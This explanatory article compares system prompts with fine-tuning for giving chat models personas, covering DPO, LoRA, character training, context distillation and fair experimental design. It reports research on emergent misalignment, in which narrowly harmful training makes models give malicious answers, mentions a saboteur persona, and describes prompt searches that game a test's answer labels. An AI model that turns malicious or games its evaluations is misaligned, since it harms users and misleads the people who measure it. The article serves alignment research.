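# Fine-tuning and system prompts as ways to give a chat model a persona: how to compare them fairly

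## How a system prompt and fine-tuning each give a chat model a persona

A chat model is a language model trained to answer people in conversation, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. These probabilities depend only on the text so far and the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A developer can therefore change the model's behaviour by changing the text or the weights.

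Developers often want to change how a chat model answers without changing what it says. A trait is a describable tendency in how a model responds, such as warmth or sarcasm. A persona is a set of traits, sometimes with a name and a history, that the model adopts. A developer can write the persona into the system prompt, which comes before the conversation and is included in every call to the model. The developer can also fine-tune the model, which changes its weights by training it further on examples that show the persona.

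Both methods are widely used. Lambert (2025), in *Opening the black box of character training*, calls prompting the simplest and most common method. The companies behind the leading chat models also rely on character training, which is fine-tuning meant to change a model's default persona. In *Crafting Model Character and Products*, a chapter of his textbook on training from human feedback, Lambert describes it as the core method for shaping those models' personalities and notes that Anthropic introduced it with Claude 3.

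### One request, carried out both ways

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) prints answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights Meta has released, before and after fine-tuning for sarcasm. When a user asks what it most likes to talk about with humans, the original model replies that it has no personal preferences and gives a numbered list of eight topics, from hobbies to education. The fine-tuned model names "the usual human dramas" and asks why anyone still finds a cat cute when it demands food at four in the morning.

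A developer could also ask for sarcasm in the system prompt, without changing the weights. Two words might be enough, but a fuller version would be a constitution, a written list of statements that describe the persona. Maiya and colleagues' constitution for sarcasm has ten statements, including "I use irony generously to highlight contradictions or foolishness". Their system prompt combines this list with a few sentences that name the assistant, describe it as a new AI system and tell it not to disclose its traits. The whole prompt is under 300 words.

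| | Prompted model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model receives | System prompt stating the trait, then the question | The question alone |
| Weights | The original ones | The original ones plus the changes from fine-tuning |
| How to remove the trait | Delete the instruction | Go back to the original weights |

Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, $\pi_\theta$ the fine-tuned model, $c$ the system prompt, $x$ the user's question and $y$ the answer. The prompted model samples its answers from $\pi_0(y \mid c, x)$, and the fine-tuned model samples its answers from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$.

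### How fine-tuning changes the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects questions and answers that show the trait. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make each token of those answers more probable, given the question and the tokens before it. The data include no examples of answers to avoid.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, adds the answers to avoid. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human preferences. Each training item has a question $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and training minimises the average over all items of

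$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first fraction measures how much more probable the preferred answer is under the new model than under the original, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the new model close to the original.

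Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training raises the log-probability of a sarcastic answer by 10 and lowers that of a plain one by 10. The bracket then equals 2 and the loss falls to about 0.13. The update weights wrongly ranked pairs more heavily, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

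The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even when the preferred answer loses probability, as long as the rejected answer loses more. A DPO run therefore does not guarantee that the model gets better at writing the preferred kind of answer.

Either kind of fine-tuning can change all of the weights, but researchers often train a small add-on instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed the usual form. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA leaves $W_0$ as it is and uses

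$$W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the model starts out unchanged. The pair of small matrices is known as an adapter. A developer can add it into the weights for good, subtract it again, or swap it for another; in principle one can also multiply it by some factor to apply less or more of the change.

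### The Open Character Training pipeline

Companies publish little about how they train character. Maiya and colleagues published the steps, data and resulting models of their pipeline, which they describe as the first open implementation of character training. They applied it to three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and eleven personas, including some pleasant ones, such as "loving", and one deliberately malicious one.

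The researchers began by writing a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each persona, and revised the statements after testing early models. Anthropic's earlier constitutions instead instructed a model to choose whichever of two responses better fitted a principle. Statements that begin "I am" can go straight into a system prompt as a role for the model to play.

Maiya and colleagues next took a public set of general prompts, LIMA, and added some that would bring out the persona. For each statement in the constitution, they wrote five prompts by hand and had a larger Llama model produce 45 more, for a total of about 500 per persona. Few of these mention the trait. The prompts for sarcasm include a complaint about traffic and a request for a plan to bring peace to a medieval kingdom.

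For each question, the preferred answer comes from the teacher, a stronger model called GLM 4.5 Air, with the constitution in its system prompt. The rejected answer comes from the student, the model being trained, without that prompt. The researchers discard the teacher's system prompt and reasoning, then train the student on the questions and answers with DPO, using a LoRA adapter of rank 64. To guard against the weakness of plain DPO described above, they add a loss term that directly rewards the student for giving the preferred answers a high probability.

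Two different models wrote the answers in each pair, so the answers differ in more than the trait. The student may pick up the teacher's length, layout and phrasing along with its sarcasm. In the example above, fine-tuning removed the numbered list as well as the politeness. We can't tell from the answer whether the list disappeared because it was unsarcastic or because GLM 4.5 Air writes fewer lists.

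The last stage is supervised fine-tuning on 12,000 texts that the student itself produces after DPO. Maiya and colleagues gave it ten requests for self-reflection, such as writing a letter to an earlier version of itself or a long encyclopedia-style biography, and collected 1,000 responses to each. They also had it hold 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Half of these came with an invitation to reflect, and in the other half the two copies could discuss anything. The constitution was again in the system prompt while the student generated these texts. Before training, the researchers removed that prompt from the self-reflections and, for the conversations, replaced it with a short version that explains the situation but lists no traits. The training data for both stages total about 14 million tokens for each combination of model and persona.

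This stage is meant to supply details of character that the constitution leaves out. One biography that Llama generated in its "nonchalant" persona expands the model's name to "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The sarcastic model's answer about favourite topics also changed. After DPO alone it strung together jokes about people, but after this stage it mocked the idea of asking a program for its preferences. The researchers picked these single answers as illustrations, so they show what kind of change can occur but not how often it does. Maiya and colleagues only speculate about why the self-generated text helps.

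### Context distillation, the link between the methods

The DPO stage has an ancestor that makes the relation between prompting and training easier to see. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted a model to behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They first got this from a prompt made of fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words long. They then trained a model to behave, with no prompt, as the prompted model did, and named the procedure context distillation. Its loss is

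$$D_{KL}\left(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\right)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is text from a large general collection, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ the one in training. The symbol $D_{KL}$ stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, which is zero when they agree. The effect of the prompt thus becomes the training target.

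This differs from training on the words of the prompt, as Askell and colleagues showed with a list of numbers. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt gives a very high probability to 64 as the next item. A model fine-tuned on the same list does not give 64 a high probability at the start of a fresh text, but it becomes more likely to produce lists of that kind. By the same reasoning, a model fine-tuned on the bare text of a sarcastic constitution might get better at writing constitutions without becoming more sarcastic.

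Askell and colleagues compared the distilled model with the prompted one and found similar levels of toxic language. Human raters who compared the two in conversation preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. The researchers read this as weak evidence that distillation loses a little of the prompt's effect.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) later generalised the method. The same model answers from a fuller prompt and is then trained to give that answer from a shorter one. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead trains on text the student writes without the prompt, using the prompted teacher's probabilities to correct it token by token. The paper tested system prompts for medical questions and for spotting unsafe statements. On the medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.4% with no prompt, 72.2%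 with the prompt, 75.2% after ordinary context distillation and 76.7% after the on-policy version.

So a model trained to copy a prompt's effects can outperform the prompted model, at least on tasks with right answers. This may be partly because the trained model has had practice. In a parallel experiment on mathematics and text games, Ye and colleagues attribute a similar advantage to the training questions, which the prompted model never saw. They also chose the checkpoint from that training run with the highest test accuracy, which biases the comparison in the trained model's favor. Neither they nor Askell and colleagues set out to compare personas such as "sarcastic".

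Open Character Training differs from strict context distillation in two ways. The teacher is a different model from the student, and the student learns from pairs of answers rather than by matching the teacher's probabilities. Comparing its trained models with the same student given a system prompt therefore tests more than where the trait is stored.

### An instruction and a default

If context distillation worked perfectly on every possible text, the trained model would behave exactly like the prompted one, even when a user asks it to drop the persona. In practice, training covers a limited set of texts, mostly ordinary questions, and the model's behaviour on other texts depends on how the training generalises.

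Prompted and trait-trained models may react differently when a user later writes "respond naturally". In a model prompted to be sarcastic, the trait is one instruction among other text. The user's request conflicts with that instruction, and the model's default manner was never sarcastic. Training a model to be sarcastic changes the default itself, so "naturally" may now mean "sarcastically". Maiya and colleagues compare this to the difference between an actor's performance on stage and the same person's behaviour off it, and they expect well-trained traits to persist when the role-play stops.

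The argument has limits, because a user can still ask a trait-trained model for a neutral tone, and a model that follows instructions well should comply. Prompting also has the advantage that the instruction is present on every call, including calls about subjects far from the training data. Askell and colleagues thought prompting could be better when very little data is available.

### Practical reasons to compare them

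One reason to fine-tune a persona into a model is that a system prompt takes up room in the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can read at once. The prompt also requires computation on every call unless the developer stores and reuses the result. The prompt of Askell and colleagues filled more than half of their models' 8,192-token window. A two-word prompt uses almost no space or computation, so saving them is a weak reason to fine-tune. A LoRA adapter adds no delay once the developer has merged it into the weights.

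A prompt is usually easier to revise than a trained persona. A developer can edit a sentence and see the effect at once, whereas changing a trained persona usually requires new data and another training run. Adapters make it easier to keep many personas. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, but Hu and colleagues reduced the part specific to one task to 35 megabytes. Once a developer merges an adapter into the model, however, it is awkward to serve different personas in the same batch, a problem that prompts do not have.

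The two methods may also differ in reliability, meaning whether the persona appears when it should and persists when the conversation works against it. Reliability is the usual argument for training a persona despite the cost, but published comparisons disagree about which method is more reliable. Lambert, who co-wrote *Open Character Training* and considers trained personas more robust, also writes that as of 2026 the core trade-offs of character training are not known.

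## What to compare, and how to match the two methods

Published comparisons of prompting and training disagree partly because "which works better?" can mean three things. A developer may want the best persona, whichever method produces it. A researcher may want to know whether the same description has a different effect when used in a prompt than when used in training. Either may also want to know whether training has changed how the model behaves by default. These questions need different experiments and can have different answers.

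### Three questions and their experiments

To choose a method for a product, a developer can put a fixed amount of work into a system prompt, the same amount into training, and compare the two on fresh questions. The training data can come from a stronger model and the prompt can include worked examples, since the developer could use both in practice. The result helps the developer choose, but it gives little insight into why one method did better, because that method may have had better data or a better description of the trait.

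To learn whether the same constitution has different effects as a prompt and as training, a researcher has to remove any other advantage that either method has. Both methods should start from the same constitution and the same model, and the training data should contain nothing that the prompted model lacked. The simplest way to do this is to have the prompted model write the training answers. If the trained model then behaves differently from the prompted one, better material can't be the reason.

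A model has a trait by default if it shows the trait when nothing in its prompt mentions it. A system prompt leaves the default unchanged by definition, so the comparison here is between two fine-tuned models, one trained on the persona and the other on unrelated data, with no mention of the trait in either prompt. This tests whether the persona training changed the default, and by more than the unrelated training did.

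These questions can easily have different answers. A model trained on its own prompted answers might show the trait exactly as strongly as the prompted model, but its default behavior would still have changed. A third model, trained on a stronger model's answers, might outperform both. The main comparison by Maiya and colleagues is of this last kind. Their results are relevant to a developer's choice of method, and to some extent to the default, but they can't show that a description works better as training than as a prompt.

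### Six conditions

Most of these comparisons fit into a single design with three models and two system prompts. The models are the original model, the trait-trained model, and a neutral-trained control, which is trained by the same procedure on data that do not express the trait. Each model answers the same questions twice, once with a neutral system prompt and once with a trait prompt of the same length.

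*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), which is about making a persona hard to bring out, has a convenient notation for the quantity to measure. For a persona $p$, weights $\theta$, system prompt $c$ and question $x$, the expected expression of the persona is

$$E_p(\theta; c, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)}\left[s_p(x, y)\right]$$

where $s_p(x,y)$ is the score that an answer $y$ receives for the persona. The formula averages over all the answers the model might give to one question. Averaging again over a set of questions gives one number for each of the six conditions. Below, $O$, $N$ and $T$ stand for the original, neutral-trained and trait-trained weights, and $n$ and $t$ for the neutral and trait prompts, so $E_{T,n}$ is the trait strength of the trait-trained model under a neutral prompt.

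| Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| $E_{O,t} - E_{O,n}$ | The effect of stating the trait in the prompt |
| $E_{N,n} - E_{O,n}$ | The effect of the training procedure, without the trait |
| $E_{T,n} - E_{N,n}$ | The effect of the trait in the training data |
| $E_{T,n} - E_{O,t}$ | The practical difference between the two methods |
| $E_{N,t} - E_{O,t}$ | Whether training as such changes how well a trait prompt works |
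| $E_{T,t} - E_{T,n}$ | What a trait prompt still adds after trait training |

Suppose that an LLM judge scores sarcasm from 0 to 100 and a study obtains the following averages. The numbers are invented.

| | Neutral prompt | Trait prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 5 | 70 |
| Neutral-trained weights | 12 | 66 |
| Trait-trained weights | 74 | 85 |

The trait-trained model scores 74 and the prompted one scores 70. But the neutral-trained model scores 12 and the original scores 5, so seven of the trait-trained model's points came from the training procedure. Perhaps the training answers were shorter and blunter, and the judge scored some of the bluntness as sarcasm. The trait in the training data added 62 points, slightly less than the 65 that the prompt added. Without the neutral-trained model, researchers would see only the four-point lead and might attribute it to the depth of trained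 character. The lead is still useful to a developer, because users will see it whatever its cause, but it is very weak evidence about how weights and instructions carry a trait.

The second column shows whether the effects of the two methods add up. The trait prompt adds 54 points to the neutral-trained model but only 11 to the trait-trained one, so training had already produced most of the effect the prompt could have. The scale's upper limit may also explain part of the smaller gain, since a model that already scores 74 can gain at most 26 points. The same column helps interpret studies that test trained models only with the trait in the prompt, such as BIG5-CHAT, an experiment on personality traits covered in a later section. These studies measure $E_{T,t}$, and $E_{T,n}$ could be much lower.

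The neutral prompt needs as much care as the trait prompt. The system prompt used by Maiya and colleagues contains general sentences about the assistant as well as a list of traits. If the comparison condition has no system prompt, any difference could come from the general sentences rather than the traits. A better neutral prompt keeps the general sentences and replaces the list of traits with equally long statements about something irrelevant.

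Experiments on distilling prompts often use an empty prompt instead. *When Context Returns* (2026), for example, deleted everything between the markers that enclose the system prompt and left the markers in place. This is a sensible way to measure what a prompt contributes as a whole, but it can't separate the trait's effect from that of the rest of the text. The software for some chat models also inserts a default system prompt when the developer supplies none, so a researcher who wants an empty prompt should inspect the text that reaches the model.

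If the training examples have no system prompt but the test conditions use a neutral one, the fine-tuned model is tested in a format it wasn't trained on, and it may show less of the trait for that reason alone. Using the same neutral prompt in training and testing avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether the trait would persist under other prompts. Asking a few test questions with a neutral prompt that wasn't used in training would help to settle that.

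### Why a neutral-trained model is necessary

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways unrelated to the trait. *Context Awareness*, a report on work done in early 2026, contains an example. The researchers were testing whether character training protects against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, starts to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

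They took the eleven persona adapters that Maiya and colleagues had released for Qwen 2.5 7B. Each adapter stayed frozen while they trained a second one on top of it with harmful data: bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. The original Qwen received the same harmful training without a persona underneath. The researchers then asked every model eight general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and collected 50 answers to each. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they agreed with human values, and the researchers counted scores of 30 or below as critically misaligned. (A fourth harmful dataset, of insecure code, had so little effect on any model that they left it out of the main results.)

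The original Qwen gave critically misaligned answers 84 times in 1,200 (7.0%). All eleven persona models, including the mathematical, poetic and sarcastic ones, had lower rates, ranging from 4.4% for the humorous model to 6.0%. A model trained to be a hidden saboteur had a rate of 6.0%.

With eleven such different personas, it is more natural to explain the protection against harmful training by something they share than by a particular trait such as humour. *Context Awareness* favours the idea that the pipeline teaches a model to tell different kinds of message apart, so that it treats harmful examples as facts about a task and not about itself. It also considers a simpler explanation, that any well-defined character gives later training more to undo. A still simpler possibility is that an extra adapter of any kind has the same effect. Comparing the persona models with the original can't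 distinguish these explanations, because the persona models differ from it in all of these ways at once.

The researchers have since described a control that could help show whether the resistance comes from the traits or from the training itself. They plan to write a neutral constitution, with statements to the effect that the assistant answers questions when asked, and put it through the same pipeline. They are also considering training an adapter on varied data without any constitution. If both models resist harmful training as well as the humorous one does, extra fine-tuning of any kind is probably enough. If only the model with the neutral constitution resists, something about the pipeline matters. If neither resists, the traits themselves become the best explanation.

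The Qwen result is weaker than "eleven out of eleven" suggests. All eleven rates are compared with that of the same model, so if harmful training happened to affect that model unusually strongly, all eleven persona models would look protected. The saboteur model gave 72 critical answers and the comparison model gave 84, a difference of one percentage point with a standard error of about the same size. The humorous model's gap of 2.6 points is nearly three standard errors, but it is also the largest of the eleven. Both calculations treat the answers as independent, although 50 answers to the same question are not. The difference in average scores is clearer, with the persona models at 84.6 to 85.8 and the original model at 80.0.

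The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. After the same harmful training, the sarcastic version of Llama 3.1 8B had an average score of 65.9, against 85.0 for the original Llama, and 17.2% of its answers were critically misaligned. Two of the kinder personas gave no such answers. The researchers also wrote a new constitution for Qwen that dealt only with recognising kinds of message. The resulting model gave critically misaligned answers 7.9% of the time, slightly worse than the original, though this rate comes from only about 240 answers. So the content of the constitution probably matters as well as the procedure. Comparison with a neutral-trained model would show how much each contributes.

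Maiya and colleagues' own results contain another hint of an effect shared by all personas. They ran three persona versions of Qwen on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. The original model scored 59.5%, while the versions trained to be loving, malicious or devoted to human flourishing scored between 67% and 70%. None of these personas has anything to do with resolving ambiguous sentences, so the improvement more likely came from something in the training that all three received.

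### How to build the neutral-trained model

A neutral constitution keeps every step of the pipeline and changes only what the statements are about. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used a simpler version of this control. Their main experiment raised 24 traits, one at a time, with a system prompt, with examples in the prompt and with two kinds of training. For the control, they built datasets the same way as their trait datasets but without targeting any trait, and called this training on "nothing in particular". They trained three copies of each of their three models on this data. Even this training shifted some traits, which is the reason to measure its effect instead of assuming it has none.

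Which form of control to use depends on the method being tested. For supervised fine-tuning on a set of answers, generic data are a close match. They do not reproduce the self-reflections and self-conversations in Maiya and colleagues' pipeline, so a neutral constitution is the better control there. However, a completely neutral constitution may be hard to write. For example, a statement about reading the user's message carefully before replying could make a model more attentive. The researcher should therefore score the neutral training answers for the trait before using them.

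Several further details have to match:

- The neutral and trait data should use the same questions wherever possible, with answers of similar length.
- The same model should write the answers in both sets.
- The number of training steps, the learning rate and the size of the adapter should be equal.

With DPO, the rejected answers need matching too. In the pipeline of Maiya and colleagues, each neutral pair would have an answer from GLM 4.5 Air under the neutral constitution as the chosen answer and the student's usual plain answer as the rejected one. Training on these pairs would help explain why the sarcastic Llama's answer no longer had a numbered list. If the neutral-trained Llama also stops writing lists, the change came from imitating GLM 4.5 Air; otherwise, sarcasm is the better explanation.

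An easier substitute is to use models trained for other traits. Hunter and colleagues average the shifts that training on all the other traits produces, and call this average "drift". Anyone with the eleven published persona adapters could do something similar without training a new model. But the other personas are not neutral. A humorous model may well be more sarcastic than the original, so subtracting its score would hide part of the effect of sarcasm training. Leaving out the obviously related personas helps, but requires some judgement about which ones those are.

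### Giving both methods the same information

Many comparisons train one model on hundreds of examples but prompt the other with only a phrase. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared a Qwen 2.5 model fine-tuned to respond in a paranoid way with the same model instructed to "act paranoid". The prompted model mixed its acting with refusals, disclaimers that an AI does not really feel paranoia, and advice to seek professional help. The fine-tuned model gave detailed suspicions about a boss and friends, with no disclaimers. The researchers took this as a sign that fine-tuning had changed the model's underlying tendencies, while prompting had produced only a superficial imitation.

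The fine-tuned model's default does seem to have changed. The conclusion about prompting is less certain, because the instruction encourages the model to put on a performance and doesn't tell it to leave out disclaimers. Maiya and colleagues' system prompt includes a sentence that forbids such disclaimers and commentary. A prompt with that sentence and ten statements on how a paranoid person interprets events might have removed much of the difference. It might also have failed because the model's safety training overrode the instruction, which would have been a much more interesting result.

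Maiya and colleagues removed the most obvious inequality by using one constitution for both methods, and they used the same template for the prompted model as for the teacher. Several differences remained. The training questions showed the student many situations in which the trait should appear, while the prompted model had to infer these situations from ten general statements. The teacher also reasoned before it answered, and the researchers wrote the opening of that reasoning so that it began with how to express the traits. The student's training answers benefited from this reasoning.

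Access to the judge's scores also gives a method information. One training method that Hunter and colleagues used was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers to a question and training favours those that score above the group's average. The scores were trait ratings from the same LLM judge that the researchers later used to measure the trait. A model trained on these scores can learn to produce whatever that judge rates highly, including habits that a human reader would not call the trait. A system prompt written from the trait's definition does not benefit from the judge's scores. It would be fairer to compare GRPO with a search over prompts that uses those scores, and a second judge that had no part in training or search could check the results of both.

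Researchers faced the same problem earlier when they compared fine-tuning with in-context learning, which means placing worked examples in the prompt. By 2023, in-context learning had a reputation for coping better than fine-tuning with questions unlike the examples. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that the earlier comparisons had used models of different sizes for the two methods. They repeated the comparison using the same models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and the same number of examples for both methods. They found that fine-tuned models could cope well with unfamiliar questions too.

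Their tasks had right answers, so the finding is not direct evidence about personas. The method carries over well, though, because a researcher can put answers that show a trait into the system prompt and train another copy of the model on the same answers. Hunter and colleagues came close to this, with eight question-and-answer pairs in the prompt and 50 in the training set, all from the same pool. With equal numbers, the methods would differ only in how they use the examples. Large training sets cannot be matched exactly, since 12,000 transcripts do not fit in an ordinary prompt. A developer choosing a method should count the ability to use more examples as an advantage of training, but a researcher testing whether the same description has different effects when prompted and when trained in should not.

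### Who writes the training answers

The largest difference in information between the two methods usually comes from the teacher model. If GLM 4.5 Air writes wittier answers than Llama 3.1 8B, then a Llama trained on those answers has learned from good jokes that Llama might never have produced when given only the constitution. The trained model could then win because training conveys a persona better than a prompt does, or only because GLM 4.5 Air writes better sarcasm.

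Using an earlier version of their set-up, Hunter and colleagues found direct evidence that a student model picks up its teacher's own character. They had three models answer ordinary questions, with no instructions about any trait, and trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the answers. For each trait, they measured how far the teacher differed from the original Llama and how far the trained Llama had moved. Across traits, the correlation between the two was 0.90 with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, 0.71 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.38 with Nemotron-120B, the last no better than chance. So Llama moved in the teacher's direction with two of the three teachers. The correlations don't show that the shifts were large, but they are reason enough to use the same teacher for the neutral data as for the trait data.

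Context distillation can remove the stronger teacher by having the original model teach itself. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes distilling from many questions as more robust than distilling from one, which matters for a persona that should appear everywhere. The on-policy method of Ye and colleagues could serve the same purpose.

| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Trained on its own prompted answers, against the prompted model | The effect of moving the same behaviour into the weights |
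| Trained on a stronger teacher's answers, against trained on its own | The teacher's help |
| Prompt with some of the teacher's answers, against the prompt alone | How much of that help a prompt can deliver |

Self-teaching also gives a neutral control with a useful property. Suppose that the model writes answers with no trait in its prompt and then trains on them under the same conditions. For supervised fine-tuning, the average push on the weights at the start of training is

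$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]_{\theta = \theta_0} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big|_{\theta = \theta_0} = 0$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights. The sum on the right adds up the probabilities of all possible answers. It always equals one, so it has no slope. On average, a model has nothing to learn from a fair sample of its own answers, and such a control should stay close to the original. If it moves a long way, the learning rate is probably too high or the model has gone over too few answers too many times. The result holds only for a fair sample. Maiya and colleagues drew their training texts at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting that favours the more probable words, and training on such text makes a model more predictable even when the content is neutral.

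Filtering the training data can give the fine-tuned model an unfair advantage. If the researcher has the prompted model write ten answers to each question and trains on the one with the highest trait score, the training data will show the trait more strongly than the prompted model's usual answers. A fair test would either drop the filter or let the prompted model also write ten answers at the time of use and send the highest-scoring one.

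The other is DPO, with the model's prompted answers as preferred and its unprompted ones as rejected. Training can continue past the point where the trained model matches the prompted one, so DPO could give a stronger trait than the prompt that supplied its data. This would be a benefit of training, but it would come from rewarding the contrast between the two sets of answers. To isolate the effect of moving the persona from the prompt into the weights, a study should also use plain context distillation.

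Even with self-teaching, the trained model still benefits from training on questions similar to those in the test. Testing on a different kind of question reduces that benefit. It also makes the test harder for the trained model, because the trait has to generalise to the new questions, whereas the system prompt is present on every question.

### Equal effort on both sides

A method's performance also depends on the effort put into it, and the same kind of effort can help one method a lot and another not at all. *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (2022) tested whether it helps to choose carefully which examples to label. Careful choice greatly improved in-context learning, even with only 18 labelled examples, but did not help fine-tuning. With the chosen examples, in-context learning outperformed a strong fine-tuning method. A fair comparison therefore has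 to let the effort for each method go where it helps that method most.

For personas, the usual risk is comparing a carefully trained model with a first-draft prompt. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026) gives some idea of how much a first-draft prompt can be improved. The researchers tried to suppress three tendencies (flattering agreement, false answers and a preference for short-term rewards) in the same three models that Maiya and colleagues used. Given two answers to each question, the models chose the undesirable one 62.4% of the time with no prompt and 55.5% with hand-written instructions such as "Answer honestly". Four automatic methods of searching for a better prompt lowered the average to between 45.8% and 53.6%.

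So the best search gained nearly ten points over the hand-written instructions, more than those instructions had gained over having none. The averages are rough because the ideal rate for flattery is 50%, not zero. The experiment included no fine-tuned model, and choosing between two options is quite different from holding a conversation in character. Still, a study that compares a trained model with one hand-written prompt could easily understate how well prompting works by a similar amount.

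A search can find prompts that exploit a test's format. In one test, the flattering answer was often labeled "(A)", and some of the prompts the search found contained the letter B, which improved the score by making the model more likely to copy that letter. Many others were unreadable fragments in several languages. A developer would reject such prompts for a product, so the search should have the same limits as a human author: readable text, a maximum length, and scoring on free conversation. A gentler search can meet these limits. Saini and colleagues' method started from "Let's think critically and disagree if necessary", which had an error rate of 69%, and arrived at "think twice and ask if necessary. Yet", which lowered it to 56%.

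Searching for a better prompt does not always help. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compares automatic prompt optimisers on five models and seven benchmarks, including question answering and programming. The average score was 59.0 without optimisation. Five existing optimisers raised it to between 59.8 and 61.5, and the paper's own method reached 63.5. On one programming benchmark, three of the existing optimisers produced prompts that scored lower than the starting prompt. A comparison should therefore keep the starting prompt among the candidates and should not treat the result of a single optimiser run as the best that prompting can do.

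Training is also sensitive to its settings. Hunter and colleagues first trained every model for one pass over their 50 examples, which in batches of eight is only six or seven updates to the weights. One pass had no measurable effect on the largest model, Nemotron-3-Super-120B, so they used three passes there. A study that kept to one pass for every model would have reported that fine-tuning can't give this model a trait.

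The remedy is to set aside development questions, separate from both the training questions and the final test, and use them to make every choice for both methods. For prompting, the choices are the wording, the length and any examples. For training, they include the learning rate, the number of passes and the amount of data. Both methods should get the same stated budget. A study might allow 40 candidate prompts and 40 candidate training settings and score each on 100 development questions, or 4,000 answers and 4,000 judgements per method. Both methods should also aim for the same target, such as the highest trait strength among candidates that remain coherent. The final test is run only once, at the end.

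Testing equal numbers of candidates does not mean equal effort, because a new prompt takes seconds to write and a training run may take hours. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), another paper on prompt optimisation, offers a good way to record effort. For each method, the researchers counted the calls and tokens used by the model under test and by the model proposing new prompts, then converted them into a price, although they left out the cost of the proposing model's reasoning. They stopped rival methods after about 300 evaluations and acknowledged that this might hold some of them back, because one was designed to try as many as 1,600 prompts. A comparison with fine-tuning could add the cost of producing training data, the computing time and the hours of human work. No single measure of effort is right for everyone, so if the ranking changes between equal numbers of candidates and equal effort,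 the study should report both results.

The effort that goes into the constitution is easy to miss. Maiya and colleagues revised theirs using early trained models but not prompted ones, so the wording may suit training better, even though both methods received identical text. *When Context Returns* used system prompts that an automatic optimiser had tuned for each model, and only then distilled them, so their wording may suit prompting better.

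A study could handle this by preparing two versions of the constitution, one revised by testing it on prompted models and the other by testing it on trained models, and then trying both methods with both versions. If training does better with both versions, the wording doesn't explain its advantage. If each method does better with the version revised for it, the results mostly reflect which method the text was revised for.

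## How to measure the strength of a trait

Every difference in the six-condition design depends on $s_p(x,y)$, the persona score of a single answer. Researchers can ask the model about itself, have a judge read its answers, train a classifier to recognise the persona, or set the model a task and record what it does. These measures can give different results for the same model, and some favour either fine-tuning or system prompts for reasons unrelated to the trait.

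### What a high score can mean

Suppose a user's train has been cancelled for the third time this week, and they ask how to claim a refund. Here are four answers an assistant might give, with varying degrees of sarcasm.

| Level | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | You can usually claim on the train company's website. Have your ticket and the departure time ready. |
| Light | Three in one week, so at least they're consistent. You can usually claim on the company's website. Have your ticket and the departure time ready. |
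| Strong | Ah, the timetable, that much-loved work of fiction. Claim on the company's website, with your ticket and the time at which your train heroically failed to exist. |
| Caricature | Oh WOW, a cancelled train! Who could EVER have predicted it? Trains, RUNNING? What a concept! I am simply SPEECHLESS. |

Strength is the amount of sarcasm in an answer, and most judges would probably say it increases down the table. The last answer is a caricature, which exaggerates the trait beyond what a sarcastic person would plausibly write, and it leaves out the refund. Appropriateness is how well the amount of sarcasm suits the occasion. The light answer suits an annoyed commuter, but if the cancellation had made the user miss a funeral, the plain answer would be better, even from an assistant with a sarcastic persona.

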